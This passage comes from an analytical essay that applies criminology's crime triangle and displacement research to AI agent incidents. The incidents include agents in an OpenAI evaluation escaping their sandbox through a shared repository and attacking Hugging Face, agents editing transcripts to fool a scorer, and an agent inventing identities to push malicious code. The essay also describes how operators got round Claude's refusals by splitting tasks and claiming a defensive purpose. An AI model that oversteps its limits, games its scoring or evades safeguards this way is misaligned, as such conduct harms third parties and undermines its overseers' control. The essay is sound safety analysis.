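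For each incident, two researchers recorded what the agent did, whose rule it broke, and whether a responsible person could have seen and overruled the action at the time. They separately rated their confidence that an agent had done it and their confidence in the stated reason. Each researcher coded every incident before they settled their disagreements.

The published table groups the incidents into 16 rows. Confidence that an agent acted is at least partly high in 14 of them, but confidence about why it acted is high in only one, an economic experiment on price-setting. This favors a theory that can be applied without knowing the motive, and Lemieux and Abouzeid rated routine activity theory a good fit. But uncertainty about motives can hardly count against a theory that makes no claim about them, so their rating is a fairly weak endorsement.

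How the incidents were selected limits what we can conclude from them. Suppose the police have files on 18 burglaries and find that every house had an unlocked back door. They can't say how much unlocked doors matter until they know how many other houses on those streets also had unlocked back doors. Lemieux and Abouzeid similarly lack data on comparable cases where no incident occurred. They acknowledge that they can't estimate how often agents misbehave or show that any failed control was necessary or sufficient for an incident.

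Hindsight is another problem. A successful intrusion is by definition one that no guardian stopped, so a researcher who looks for an incapable guardian will always find one. Calling a guardian incapable is informative only if there is separate evidence that it was failing, and there is such evidence for the largest incident in the collection.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal package repository, a server they installed software from. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, though agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

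OpenAI's technical report describes two months of warnings before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents leaving each other messages in the repository and reaching the internet | Nobody stopped the activity |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
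| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the repository | OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the known flaws and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt repository and started a new message board | None recorded |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's software detected signs of an attack, but paged nobody at first |
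| July 19 | Agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems and set off an alert | OpenAI stopped the tests and, the next day, connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

OpenAI, as the developer, was the agents' handler. *Deviant Machines* describes the handler as absent because no automated monitor was reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI says the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI made the estimate after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

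Calling the handler "absent" is also too generous, because the handler was present but not capable. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Its staff saw agents misusing the repository on at least three occasions. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board.

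OpenAI, the handler in this case, had also partly created the inclination it was supposed to restrain, because it had mistakenly rewarded some of this behavior during training. Agents sometimes earned reward by copying a hidden answer or probing the systems around them, and both behaviors increased over training runs that contributed to the research model.

OpenAI was also the place manager, since it ran both the sandbox and the repository. The repository could fetch material from outside, and many agents shared the same credentials for it, so an agent with no internet connection of its own could get out through it. Because OpenAI filled both roles, one judgment that the tests could safely continue weakened two controls at once, which is a common-cause failure in an organization rather than in software.

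Other place managers had left openings. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. Agents also took over an application that required no login, which a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and used it as a base for the attack.

Hugging Face was the guardian. Its security software combined the early signals into a sign of an attack but, in the company's words, "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality", so no one on call received a page. Less than 13 hours after the agents first ran their own commands on one machine, they had administrator-level access to several clusters of computers. July 11 was a Saturday, so a security team that looked at the alert on Monday morning would have been far too late to prevent this.

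Hugging Face was a guardian "present but not capable" at first, but it later discovered the intrusion itself and cut off the agents' access on July 13, six days before OpenAI noticed the activity that led it to investigate. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the attackers, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company said most of them failed. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test. The slow response still limited the damage, though the agents' narrow interests probably helped, since an extortionist with the same access would have had more reason to take everything.

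### What the agents wanted

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The board was a good example of what criminologists call an offender convergence setting, a place where offenders find accomplices. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that were nearly out of time, persuading them to risk their own tasks for the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in.

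Investigators agree that the agents carried out the attack but disagree about their motive. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI also says they were looking for answers, and classifies this as reward hacking. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the secret codes that counted as answers, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed the test without the attack.

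Hugging Face's servers needed the same protection under any of these explanations, but the motive still matters for prevention. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. If OpenAI had removed the unsolved tasks, or let agents report that a task was impossible, the attack might never have started. Either change would have been cheaper than any improvement in Hugging Face's security, but a strict reading of routine activity theory gives no reason to look for such changes.

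The agents also tried to interfere with the record of what they did. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents it studied were interested in altering their transcripts, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked results, all apparently small trials. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and METR saw no sign that they were trying to fool people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's findings unless the two refer to different logs. If METR is right, a monitor that reads transcripts is relying on evidence that the agent can edit.

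METR's work provides the best independent evidence about the agents, but little about the controls. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI reading about 1,300 very long transcripts, relying heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and its agreement with METR excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and its response from the investigation. The evidence that the handler and the place manager failed therefore comes mostly from OpenAI. I am less suspicious of that evidence because it doesn't make the company look good.

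### Defending without knowing who is attacking

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* on July 16, 2026, it knew that AI agents had attacked it but not who was running them. It thought the attacker might have used an open-weights model or a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, and it reported the incident to the police. By then it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and started replacing credentials, as it would have done after an attack by a criminal gang.

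This is the clearest case on record of a defender who did not need to know where the intent behind the attack came from. It is less clear how much Hugging Face contributed to the outcome. METR found that many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended at about the same time early on July 12, for reasons it could not determine. The attack had therefore begun to fade before the company shut the agents out.

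A safeguard against misuse also briefly hindered the guardian, Hugging Face. The company first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weights model on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The filters were meant to stop malicious people and did nothing to restrain the misaligned agents in this incident.

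### A maintainer who said no

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a smaller incident later the same month. Its *Incident Report* is unusual because it counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. AISI ran seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, 122 times in total, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
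|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures imply a rate of 8 percent across all runs and 21 percent for Mythos 5, but the runs were not independent. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and it left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The rates also apply only to unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, which weakened both the handler and the place manager before the test began.

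In the most serious run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside a sealed-off environment. AISI's general security monitoring then flagged unusual traffic, and AISI staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

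Felson would expect the maintainer to act, because looking after the project was the maintainer's job. The member of the public acted despite having only general responsibility, the weakest of Felson's four levels. One such case doesn't refute his ranking, which concerns how often people at each level act.

The maintainer also had an easier job than Hugging Face's security team. Code could not enter the project until somebody approved it, so the project would have been just as safe if the maintainer had not responded, whereas the attack on Hugging Face continued until somebody intervened. AISI nevertheless warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. A more persuasive agent or a busier maintainer could have produced a different result.

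### Blocked routes and new ones

Anthropic's four incidents, which the replay experiments were based on, all happened in security exercises built by the same outside partner. According to *Deviant Machines*, the instructions did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack, and the models were told they had no internet access when a misconfiguration had in fact given it to them.

In the worst of the four cases, Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account on PyPI, a public software registry. It tried and failed to get a phone number to register for one, then found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It opened the account and published a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. PyPI and the partner that built the exercise had both failed as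 place managers.

Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found milder behavior in public records of web activity. On three occasions in May and June 2026, agents with ordinary research tasks could not get data in the normal way and began testing the data provider's website for weaknesses. One was trying to download a public file from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Minutes after a security service blocked the download, the agent probed the site, then fetched the same file from a server the institute used for testing. *Deviant Machines* reports that none of the attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded.

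Lemieux and Abouzeid see something like displacement in several of these incidents. The Australian agent changed servers. An agent in AISI's test edited its earlier activity when someone challenged it, and considered starting again under a new name. At OpenAI, the repairs of July 5 and 6 stopped the agents' first attempts to get out through the rebuilt repository. OpenAI resumed cyber tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8, after about a day of testing at most.

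These examples show that displacement can happen quickly, but not how common it is, because an agent that met an obstacle and gave up would rarely appear in an incident report. One of Anthropic's models did stop after recognizing that its target was a real company, and most of the actions against Hugging Face failed. Researchers could count thefts when car thieves switched from new cars to old ones, but no one has an equivalent count for AI agents.

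### People who direct AI agents to attack

*Deviant Machines* excludes misuse, so the misuse cases for the comparison have to come from other sources. Anthropic described two of the best-known cases in 2025, both involving its programming agent, Claude Code.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. He threatened to publish the data unless they paid, and some of his demands exceeded $500,000. Claude Code helped him break into networks, choose which data to take and decide how much to demand. Anthropic banned the accounts and developed new ways to detect similar activity, but he had already attacked many organizations by then.

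In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to target about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

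Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators got around this by splitting the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude it was working for a security firm on a defensive test. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organizations.

In the espionage case, the motivated actors were the operators, and any handlers they had in government presumably wanted the attack to succeed. Anthropic was a place manager because the operators used its service, but it intervened only after some of the break-ins. Claude's refusals should have protected the targets, but Claude could not detect the attack from the small tasks it was given. The least is known about the targets' own guardians. Most of the 30 organizations apparently kept the attackers out, but Anthropic did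 not establish how much this was due to good security and how much to the agent's mistakes, such as inventing credentials that didn't work.

Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* reports a third case, an intrusion on May 10, 2026 that the security company Sysdig recorded and described as led by an AI agent. The attacker entered through a flaw in a programming notebook that was open to the internet, took two cloud credentials from the machine, and used them to obtain another key. The attacker took data from a database in under an hour. On the victim's side, the place manager had left a vulnerable service open to anyone, and the credentials stored on it made a break-in much more rewarding.

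A person may have sent this agent, but the evidence is second-hand and the attacker remains unidentified. Before July 2026, few people would have questioned the assumption that a person was behind it. Hugging Face wrongly made a similar assumption about its own intruder.

### Failures that the two records share

Putting the cases side by side gives a rough idea of which controls failed under both kinds of intent.

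| Control | Agents acting on their own | People directing agents | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own restraint | Most agents on the message board joined the attack | Operators deceived Claude about the purpose of its tasks | Both |
| The developer's monitoring | OpenAI saw warnings and let the tests continue | Anthropic detected the campaigns after some break-ins | Both |
| Protection of credentials | Agents found working credentials in public places | Agents collected credentials from machines they had entered | Both |
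| Checks on accounts | Agents registered with invented identities or disposable email | Attackers obtained accounts with Anthropic | Both |
| The victim's detection | Hugging Face's software did not page anyone | Mostly unreported | Agents; unclear for people |
| Isolation of tests | Agents reached the internet from supposedly closed environments | Not involved | Agents only |
| Design of the task | Some tasks were impossible or had no stated limits | Not involved | Agents only |
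| People close to the attacker | Not involved | Nobody is known to have restrained the attackers | People only |

The shared failures involving credentials and accounts concern targets and places, and fixing them would often help in both cases. An expired password is useless to both a spy and an agent trying to cheat on a test. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly concludes that the Hugging Face attack used no new methods and that what was new was the operator's speed and autonomy, whether the operator is a person or a model.

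The model's restraint failed in both incidents, but grouping these failures together is misleading because they had different causes and need different remedies. Claude helped the spies because they deceived it about what they were doing. METR found that the agents attacking Hugging Face often recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. Better detection of deceptive users would help with the first problem but not the second.

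Three misuse cases are also far too few to establish a pattern, and they are not representative of misuse in general. All three are computer intrusions, so they resemble the autonomous incidents more than most misuse does. A comparison that included fraud, or attempts to get instructions for making a weapon, would probably show much less overlap.

### Other explanations

Reward hacking and badly configured tests explain much of what the autonomous agents did, and *Deviant Machines* acknowledges that technical explanations account for much of the evidence it interprets through criminology. These explanations mostly leave out why the controls failed. Reward hacking explains why the agents tried to get around the test, but not why they could reach Hugging Face or why nobody there was paged.

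Misconfiguration is an alternative explanation closer to this model, because a misconfigured test is a badly managed place. It also does not explain all of the behavior. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted limits, but agents took unsanctioned action in some runs with correct instructions.

In July, Anthropic blamed its own incidents mostly on the test setup and how people had run it, and less on the models' alignment, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief. The same controls had failed under either explanation. This is a practical advantage of the crime triangle, because a registry could start blocking disposable email addresses in July without waiting for Anthropic to settle on an explanation.

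*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) poses the most serious challenge to the framework's usefulness. Horatau, a security engineer, sees an ordinary failure of isolation, in which supposedly separate agents could all reach one shared component with network access. Security engineers have assumed for decades that attackers will sometimes escape a sandbox, so they add further barriers and monitoring. This account identifies the same failed place manager without a theory of crime.

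The triangle is most useful where responsibility crosses from one organization to another. An engineer reviewing OpenAI's sandbox might never consider the person who left credentials in a public dataset, the registry that accepted a disposable address or the victim's weekend paging rules. Assigning a handler, a guardian and a place manager to each step makes them harder to overlook. The triangle is a useful checklist, but nobody has yet shown that investigators who use it find more than good security engineers do without it.

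Some critics think that describing agents as actors excuses the people in charge. The social scientist Hannes Cools points out in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that switching off safeguards was a human decision. He is right, and that decision fits the triangle as a failure by the handler. But he also says that the system followed its instructions, which is hard to reconcile with agents writing that the attack was outside their task. Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under American computer crime law. The triangle can't answer that question because it describes roles in prevention, not legal blame.

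### What the record leaves out

Criminologists call crime that never reaches the official record the "dark figure". The dark figure for AI incidents is probably large. *Deviant Machines* reports that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 percent of samples in the training runs behind two of its disclosed cases. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts found only three of its four incidents. Transluce moved the earliest known activity of this kind from May 2026 back to March, and possibly to November 2025. OpenAI has said that reviewing its agents' logs will take months, and it has been notifying dozens of outside organizations.

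Misuse also has a dark figure of unrecorded cases, but the bias is different. Anthropic can detect an extortionist who uses its service, but not one who runs an open-weights model on his own computer. Victims may detect a break-in without learning that AI was involved. The published cases therefore come disproportionately from attackers who used a closely monitored service, and they may make developers look like more capable place managers than they are.

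The law only partly addresses these gaps. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the part of the definition of these incidents that covers deceptive models excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and it requires evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, nearly all of their incidents appear to fall outside the definition. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Neither law seems to require a count of all runs, including those without incident, which AISI published voluntarily.

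Contained cases are the best evidence about capable guardians. Suppose agents try to leave their sandboxes a thousand times in a year, and a second barrier stops 998 of them. The public record would contain only the two failures, and the barrier would look useless. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. If the logs also included blocked attempts, researchers could begin to estimate how much each control reduces the risk, instead of relying on judgment as Ozer and colleagues had to in their simulation of the Hugging Face attack.

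None of these incidents was a catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face accessed five customers' datasets, AISI found no harm from its own incident, and the extortionist's victims lost data and perhaps money. Small incidents may reveal weaknesses, such as exposed credentials, that a larger attack would exploit. But a power company would have protections that a website for sharing models lacks, and an attacker who wanted to cut off a city's electricity might behave very differently from an agent trying to pass a test.

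## What evaluations show about preventing ordinary crime

Criminologists can use decades of death records, insurance claims and household surveys to estimate how much a protective measure reduces ordinary crime, whereas nobody has a count of the attacks that AI safeguards have stopped. The criminologists' main difficulty is finding a fair comparison, because people who buy burglar alarms differ from people who don't, and cities tend to put cameras where crime is already high. Some of the most reliable studies therefore use natural experiments, in which something unrelated to a person's own risk, such as a new law, determined who got the protection.

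### Suicide and the gas supply

The removal of carbon monoxide from British household gas was a natural experiment on whether people with a strong motive switch methods. The Birmingham figures described earlier covered one city, but Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, examined all of England and Wales. Suicides there fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, and the share involving gas fell from 40 percent to almost none. Suicides continued to increase in most other European countries.

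These figures give a rough estimate of how many people switched methods. Forty percent of 5,714 is about 2,290 gas suicides, but total suicides fell by only 2,021, so suicides by other methods must have risen by about 265. Even if everyone in that increase would otherwise have used gas, about seven in eight gas suicides were not replaced by suicides using another method. This assumes that suicides by other methods would otherwise have stayed level. If they would have risen anyway, as the trend in the rest of Europe suggests, even fewer people switched.

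In *The coal gas story* (1976), Kreitman found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content fell, but suicides by other methods generally rose. The change of gas also seemed to have less effect in Scotland and the Netherlands. In *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), Clarke and Mayhew concluded that other kinds of suicide had increased there for unrelated reasons, hiding the benefit. They may be right, but a coincidental increase could explain away almost any disappointing result, so these two countries add little support.

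Clarke and Mayhew argued that blocking opportunities can prevent even deeply motivated acts. The fall in suicides in England and Wales after household gas became less toxic supports them, but strong motives do not always last. A suicidal crisis may pass in hours, whereas a thief who needs money today will probably still need it next week. Suicidal people were also not trying to get around the change in the gas supply. The fall in suicides is good evidence that displacement is not inevitable, but it is much weaker evidence about opponents who plan for months, such as terrorist groups.

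### An anti-theft device in every new car

An engine immobilizer blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition, so a thief can't start the engine by joining wires. The European Union required one in every new passenger car from October 1998. Manufacturers began fitting them before the deadline, and the share of new Dutch cars with an immobilizer rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998.

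Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used this rule to measure the device's effect on car theft. Whether a car had an immobilizer depended mostly on when it was built, not on how much its owner worried about theft. They followed 24 car models in Dutch records from 1995 to 2008, controlling for each car's model, age and year of manufacture, and for yearly changes in theft. Because the immobilizer became standard in different models in different years, they could separate its effect from gradual improvements in general car security.

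The theft rate for cars with immobilizers was 51 percent lower than for older cars, but part of the gap arose because thieves turned to the older cars. The rate for cars with immobilizers was 37 percent below the earlier level, while the rate for older cars rose by about 30 percent, though this second estimate is imprecise and the true increase could have been close to zero. Van Ours and Vollaard put the gap at 72 percent and the benefit after allowing for displacement at 46 percent. Both figures are too high because they are coefficients from an equation for the logarithm of the theft rate, where a drop of 0.72 means a 51 percent drop in the rate. The published version of their study, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives the overall reduction as 40 percent.

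This is a better result than London's steering locks achieved, where displacement may have canceled the benefit. Displacement to older cars would also fade as their owners scrapped them. Van Ours and Vollaard found no sign that thieves had moved to motorcycles, whose theft rate fell throughout the period.

The immobilizer worked best against the least determined thieves. It roughly halved thefts of the cheapest cars, which joyriders and people stranded after a night out tend to take. For executive cars, which attract professionals, the estimated reduction was about 15 percent, too small to distinguish from no effect. Professionals could steal the key from a jacket in a restaurant or haul the car away on a truck. After about ten years, some thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. The benefit against a determined attacker is likely to be closer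 to the estimate for executive cars than to the average.

The device still cost less than the thefts it prevented. It cost about 50 euros per car, and manufacturers had to fit it to 34 cars to prevent one theft, so preventing one theft cost about 1,700 euros. Van Ours and Vollaard cite an estimate that the average vehicle theft costs society about 6,600 euros.

A Dutch rule requiring builders to fit burglary protection in new homes had a similar effect. In an earlier study, Vollaard and van Ours found that burglary fell in areas with new housing without moving to areas with older, less protected homes. They concluded that by 2010 the national burglary rate was 5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The national effect was small partly because new homes replace old ones slowly.

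### When the barrier is optional

The United States did not require immobilizers, and Hyundai and Kia were slow to fit them. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), a study of insurance claims, immobilizers were standard on 26 percent of Hyundai and Kia's 2015 model lines, compared with 96 percent for all other manufacturers combined.

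Until 2020, Hyundai and Kia owners made theft claims about as often as other drivers. Then people posted videos on social media showing how to steal the cars. By the second half of 2023, theft claims were more than 11 times as frequent as in the first half of 2020, according to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024). The cars had been just as easy to steal before the videos, so their earlier safety had depended on thieves not knowing how.

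In February 2023, the manufacturers began offering a software upgrade that stops the engine from starting without the key. Upgraded cars had 46 percent fewer theft claims than eligible cars without the upgrade, and 52 percent fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle. But they had 50 percent more vandalism claims. The institute suggests that would-be thieves damaged the cars by breaking in, then failed to start them. Upgraded cars carry a warning sticker on the window, but many thieves evidently missed it or didn't believe it.

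Unlike a built-in immobilizer, the upgrade works only if owners get it installed and drivers lock the car with the key fob. By December 2024 only 41 percent of the eligible Hyundais had it, and many people lock their cars with the switch on the door handle instead. This comparison is also weaker than the Dutch one, because owners who get the upgrade may park more carefully anyway. The institute adjusted for factors such as the driver's age and location but could not adjust for how careful owners were.

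Theft claims for the eligible Hyundais fell by 71 percent between their peak in mid-2023 and December 2024. The upgrade can't directly account for most of that drop, because a 46 percent reduction in 41 percent of the cars is only about 19 percent overall. Some of the rest may be diffusion of benefits, if thieves gave up on the brand after a few failures. The craze may also have been ending on its own. The claims data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

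### Locks, lights and burglar alarms

Few countries have made household security compulsory, so most evidence about it comes from comparing people who chose different devices. *The effectiveness of burglary security devices* (Tseloni, Thompson and colleagues, 2016) used four years of data from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, with 37,416 households in the general sample and 2,245 that a burglar had entered.

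The study compared how common each set of security devices was among burgled households and among all households. Homes with no security made up 4.9 percent of all households but 36.6 percent of burgled ones, an overrepresentation by a factor of 7.46. Homes with only window and door locks were underrepresented, with a factor of 0.59. Dividing 7.46 by 0.59 gives these locks a "security protection factor" of about 12.5, where 1 means no better than having no security.

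| Devices in the home | Burglary with entry | Attempted burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Burglar alarm only | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Door double locks or deadlocks only | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| External lights on a timer or sensor only | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Window locks only | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| Window and door locks | 12.5 | 7.6 |
| Window and door locks, external lights | 34.4 | 13.9 |
| Window and door locks, external lights, alarm | 16.5 | 7.6 |
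| Window and door locks, external and indoor lights | 49.1 | 21.8 |

Combinations did far better than single devices, probably because locks and lights work in different ways. A lock slows the burglar down, and a light makes it more likely that somebody will see him while he works on the lock. Adding devices helped only up to a point. Combinations of three, four and five had average factors of 27, 30 and 29.

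Tseloni and colleagues gave little weight to the result for window locks, which they called statistically insignificant. But their test compared homes that had only window locks with the average household, which usually had several devices. The table compares them with homes that had no security, and that difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The largest numbers are uncertain. The factor of 49 depends on only 14 burgled homes, and a standard calculation suggests that the data are consistent with a true factor anywhere from about 30 to 90. The university press release *Research reveals best burglary deterrents, and identifies those most at risk* (Breese, 2019) nevertheless described homes with this combination as "49 times more protected".

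A bigger problem is selection, meaning that people who choose a measure differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their risk. People with four kinds of device probably also remember to close their windows, and they may live on a quieter street. A simple comparison would then attribute the effects of their habits and address to the locks and lights. Tseloni and colleagues did not adjust for such differences, so their figures are associations and don't measure what would happen if a particular family bought a lock.

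Income is one likely difference, but it doesn't seem to explain everything. In an earlier study, among households with incomes below £5,000, those with window locks, door locks and at least one further device had 25 times lower odds of burglary than those with no security. This compares equally poor households, but it doesn't separate careful families from careless ones.

Selection can also make a useful device look useless, and this may have happened with burglar alarms. Homes with only an alarm had a slightly higher risk of burglary than homes with no security, and homes with locks, external lights and an alarm did worse than homes with just the locks and lights. Tseloni and colleagues suggest that some owners bought alarms after an earlier burglary, and burglars often return to the same house. Other owners may have had more to steal, or may have relied on an alarm they forgot to set. An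 alarm might therefore help protect a house even though houses with alarms suffer more burglaries. Still, van Ours and Vollaard knew of no study showing that burglar alarms, despite their popularity, independently reduce burglary.

Burglars gave one reason why optional devices disappoint. Tseloni and colleagues describe a study of 50 burglars by Nee and Meenaghan, in which interviewees said that security rarely deterred them because householders were so lax about locking up. The burglars mentioned security less often than any other cue when choosing a house.

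### Cameras, patrols and people in charge of places

There is more evidence on closed-circuit television (CCTV) than on any household device. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis that pools results from 40 years of studies to estimate an average effect. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, a summary for British police, gives the main figures from the 76 studies.

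| Setting or type of scheme | Change in crime compared with areas without CCTV |
|---|---|
| All schemes | 13% lower |
| Car parks | 37% lower |
| Residential areas | 12% lower |
| Town and city centers | No significant effect |
| Schemes with active monitoring | 15% lower |
| Schemes combined with several other measures | 34% lower |

Cameras reduced vehicle crime, other property crime and drug offenses, but had no significant effect on violence. The studies did not test how the cameras worked, so explanations for this pattern are guesses. Cameras may work mainly on people who stop to consider the risk, and a man in a drunken fight is unlikely to look for a camera. Car parks may also suit cameras because they are enclosed and have few exits, and most of the crime in them involves vehicles.

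Piza and colleagues found larger effects where operators watched the footage live and could respond, and they advise against using CCTV by itself. Schemes without active monitoring had no significant effect. These results are only weak evidence that cameras need active monitoring to work. The average effect across all schemes was 13 percent, close to the 15 percent for monitored ones, so the unmonitored schemes can't have done much worse unless there were few of them. Cities also chose which schemes to monitor, and may have chosen the places where cameras were most likely to help.

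The schemes behind the 34 percent figure also added measures such as better lighting, fencing and signs, so some of the effect is due to those. The College of Policing notes that one review could not separate the effect of suburban cameras from that of street lighting installed at the same time. Street lighting may help by itself, since external lights had one of the better results among single household devices, but a light outside one house is a different measure from lamps along a whole street. *Place-Based Approaches to Reducing Violent Crime Hot Spots* (MacDonald, Knorre and colleagues, 2024) reports growing evidence that changes to the built environment can reduce even violent crime, on which cameras had no clear effect.

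Police officers on patrol are guardians who can step in. In hot-spot policing, they concentrate on the few small places where most crime happens, such as a street corner. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* describes a Kansas City, Missouri, project in which focused patrols reduced gun crime in one neighborhood without moving it nearby. In Lowell, Massachusetts, researchers randomly chose which hot spots would get policing tailored to their problems, and found no significant displacement to the surrounding blocks. Random assignment removes the selection problem, because the treated places don't differ systematically from the others.

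Wilson, Kimbrell and colleagues (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular places and found that the large majority of the measures had meaningful effects. Results from a street corner don't necessarily apply to a whole city, where the same number of officers would be spread much more thinly. Weisburd, Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?*, found 17 studies of extra patrols across police beats, precincts or entire jurisdictions.

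Place managers are harder to evaluate because they do more than one job. Welsh and Farrington (2010) group them with security guards and "defensible space" (design that helps residents oversee an area) as forms of surveillance. But a manager can also change how a place works. In the early 1990s, crime at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles dropped clearly after security was tightened, with no sign that robbers had moved to banks. In Sweden, new identification procedures that didn't require anyone to watch for suspicious customers greatly reduced check fraud, without an apparent rise in other crimes.

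The case for built-in barriers is the strongest, because it comes from natural experiments and the barriers don't depend on anyone's diligence. The case for combining measures is reasonable, but it relies on comparisons between people and cities that chose their own measures. The evidence for watchers who can intervene is weaker still for cameras, though experiments with patrols support it. The household lights suggest that visibility has some value of its own. Thieves might not have broken the window of an upgraded Hyundai if they had known about its hidden immobilizer.

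### Measuring where crime goes

To find out whether crime has moved, researchers usually compare three areas: the one with the new measure, a ring of streets around it, and a similar area far enough away to be unaffected. One way to combine the results is the weighted displacement quotient:

quotient = change in the surrounding area ÷ change in the protected area

Each change is in the ratio of an area's crimes to those in the distant area, which allows for any general trend. Suppose burglaries on a protected estate fall from 100 to 60, those in the surrounding streets rise from 100 to 110, and those in the distant area stay at 1,000. The surrounding area's ratio rises by 0.01 and the protected area's falls by 0.04, so the quotient is 0.01 divided by −0.04, or −0.25. This means that displacement may have offset a quarter of the reduction. A quotient below −1 would mean that displacement outweighed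 the benefit. A positive quotient, where crime falls in both areas, suggests diffusion of benefits.

In the most cited review, *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Guerette and Bowers examined more than 200 evaluations of situational measures and found 102 that had looked for displacement or diffusion, often in several ways. The table shows how often displacement and diffusion appeared.

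| Where the crime might have moved | Times researchers checked | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Another kind of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All checks | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Guerette and Bowers concluded that displacement is the exception and that diffusion is about equally likely. In 13 studies with enough data to measure the size of any movement between places, displacement tended to be smaller than the original benefit. Felson and Clarke's claim that displacement is usually limited therefore holds up fairly well, at least for the kinds of crime researchers have studied.

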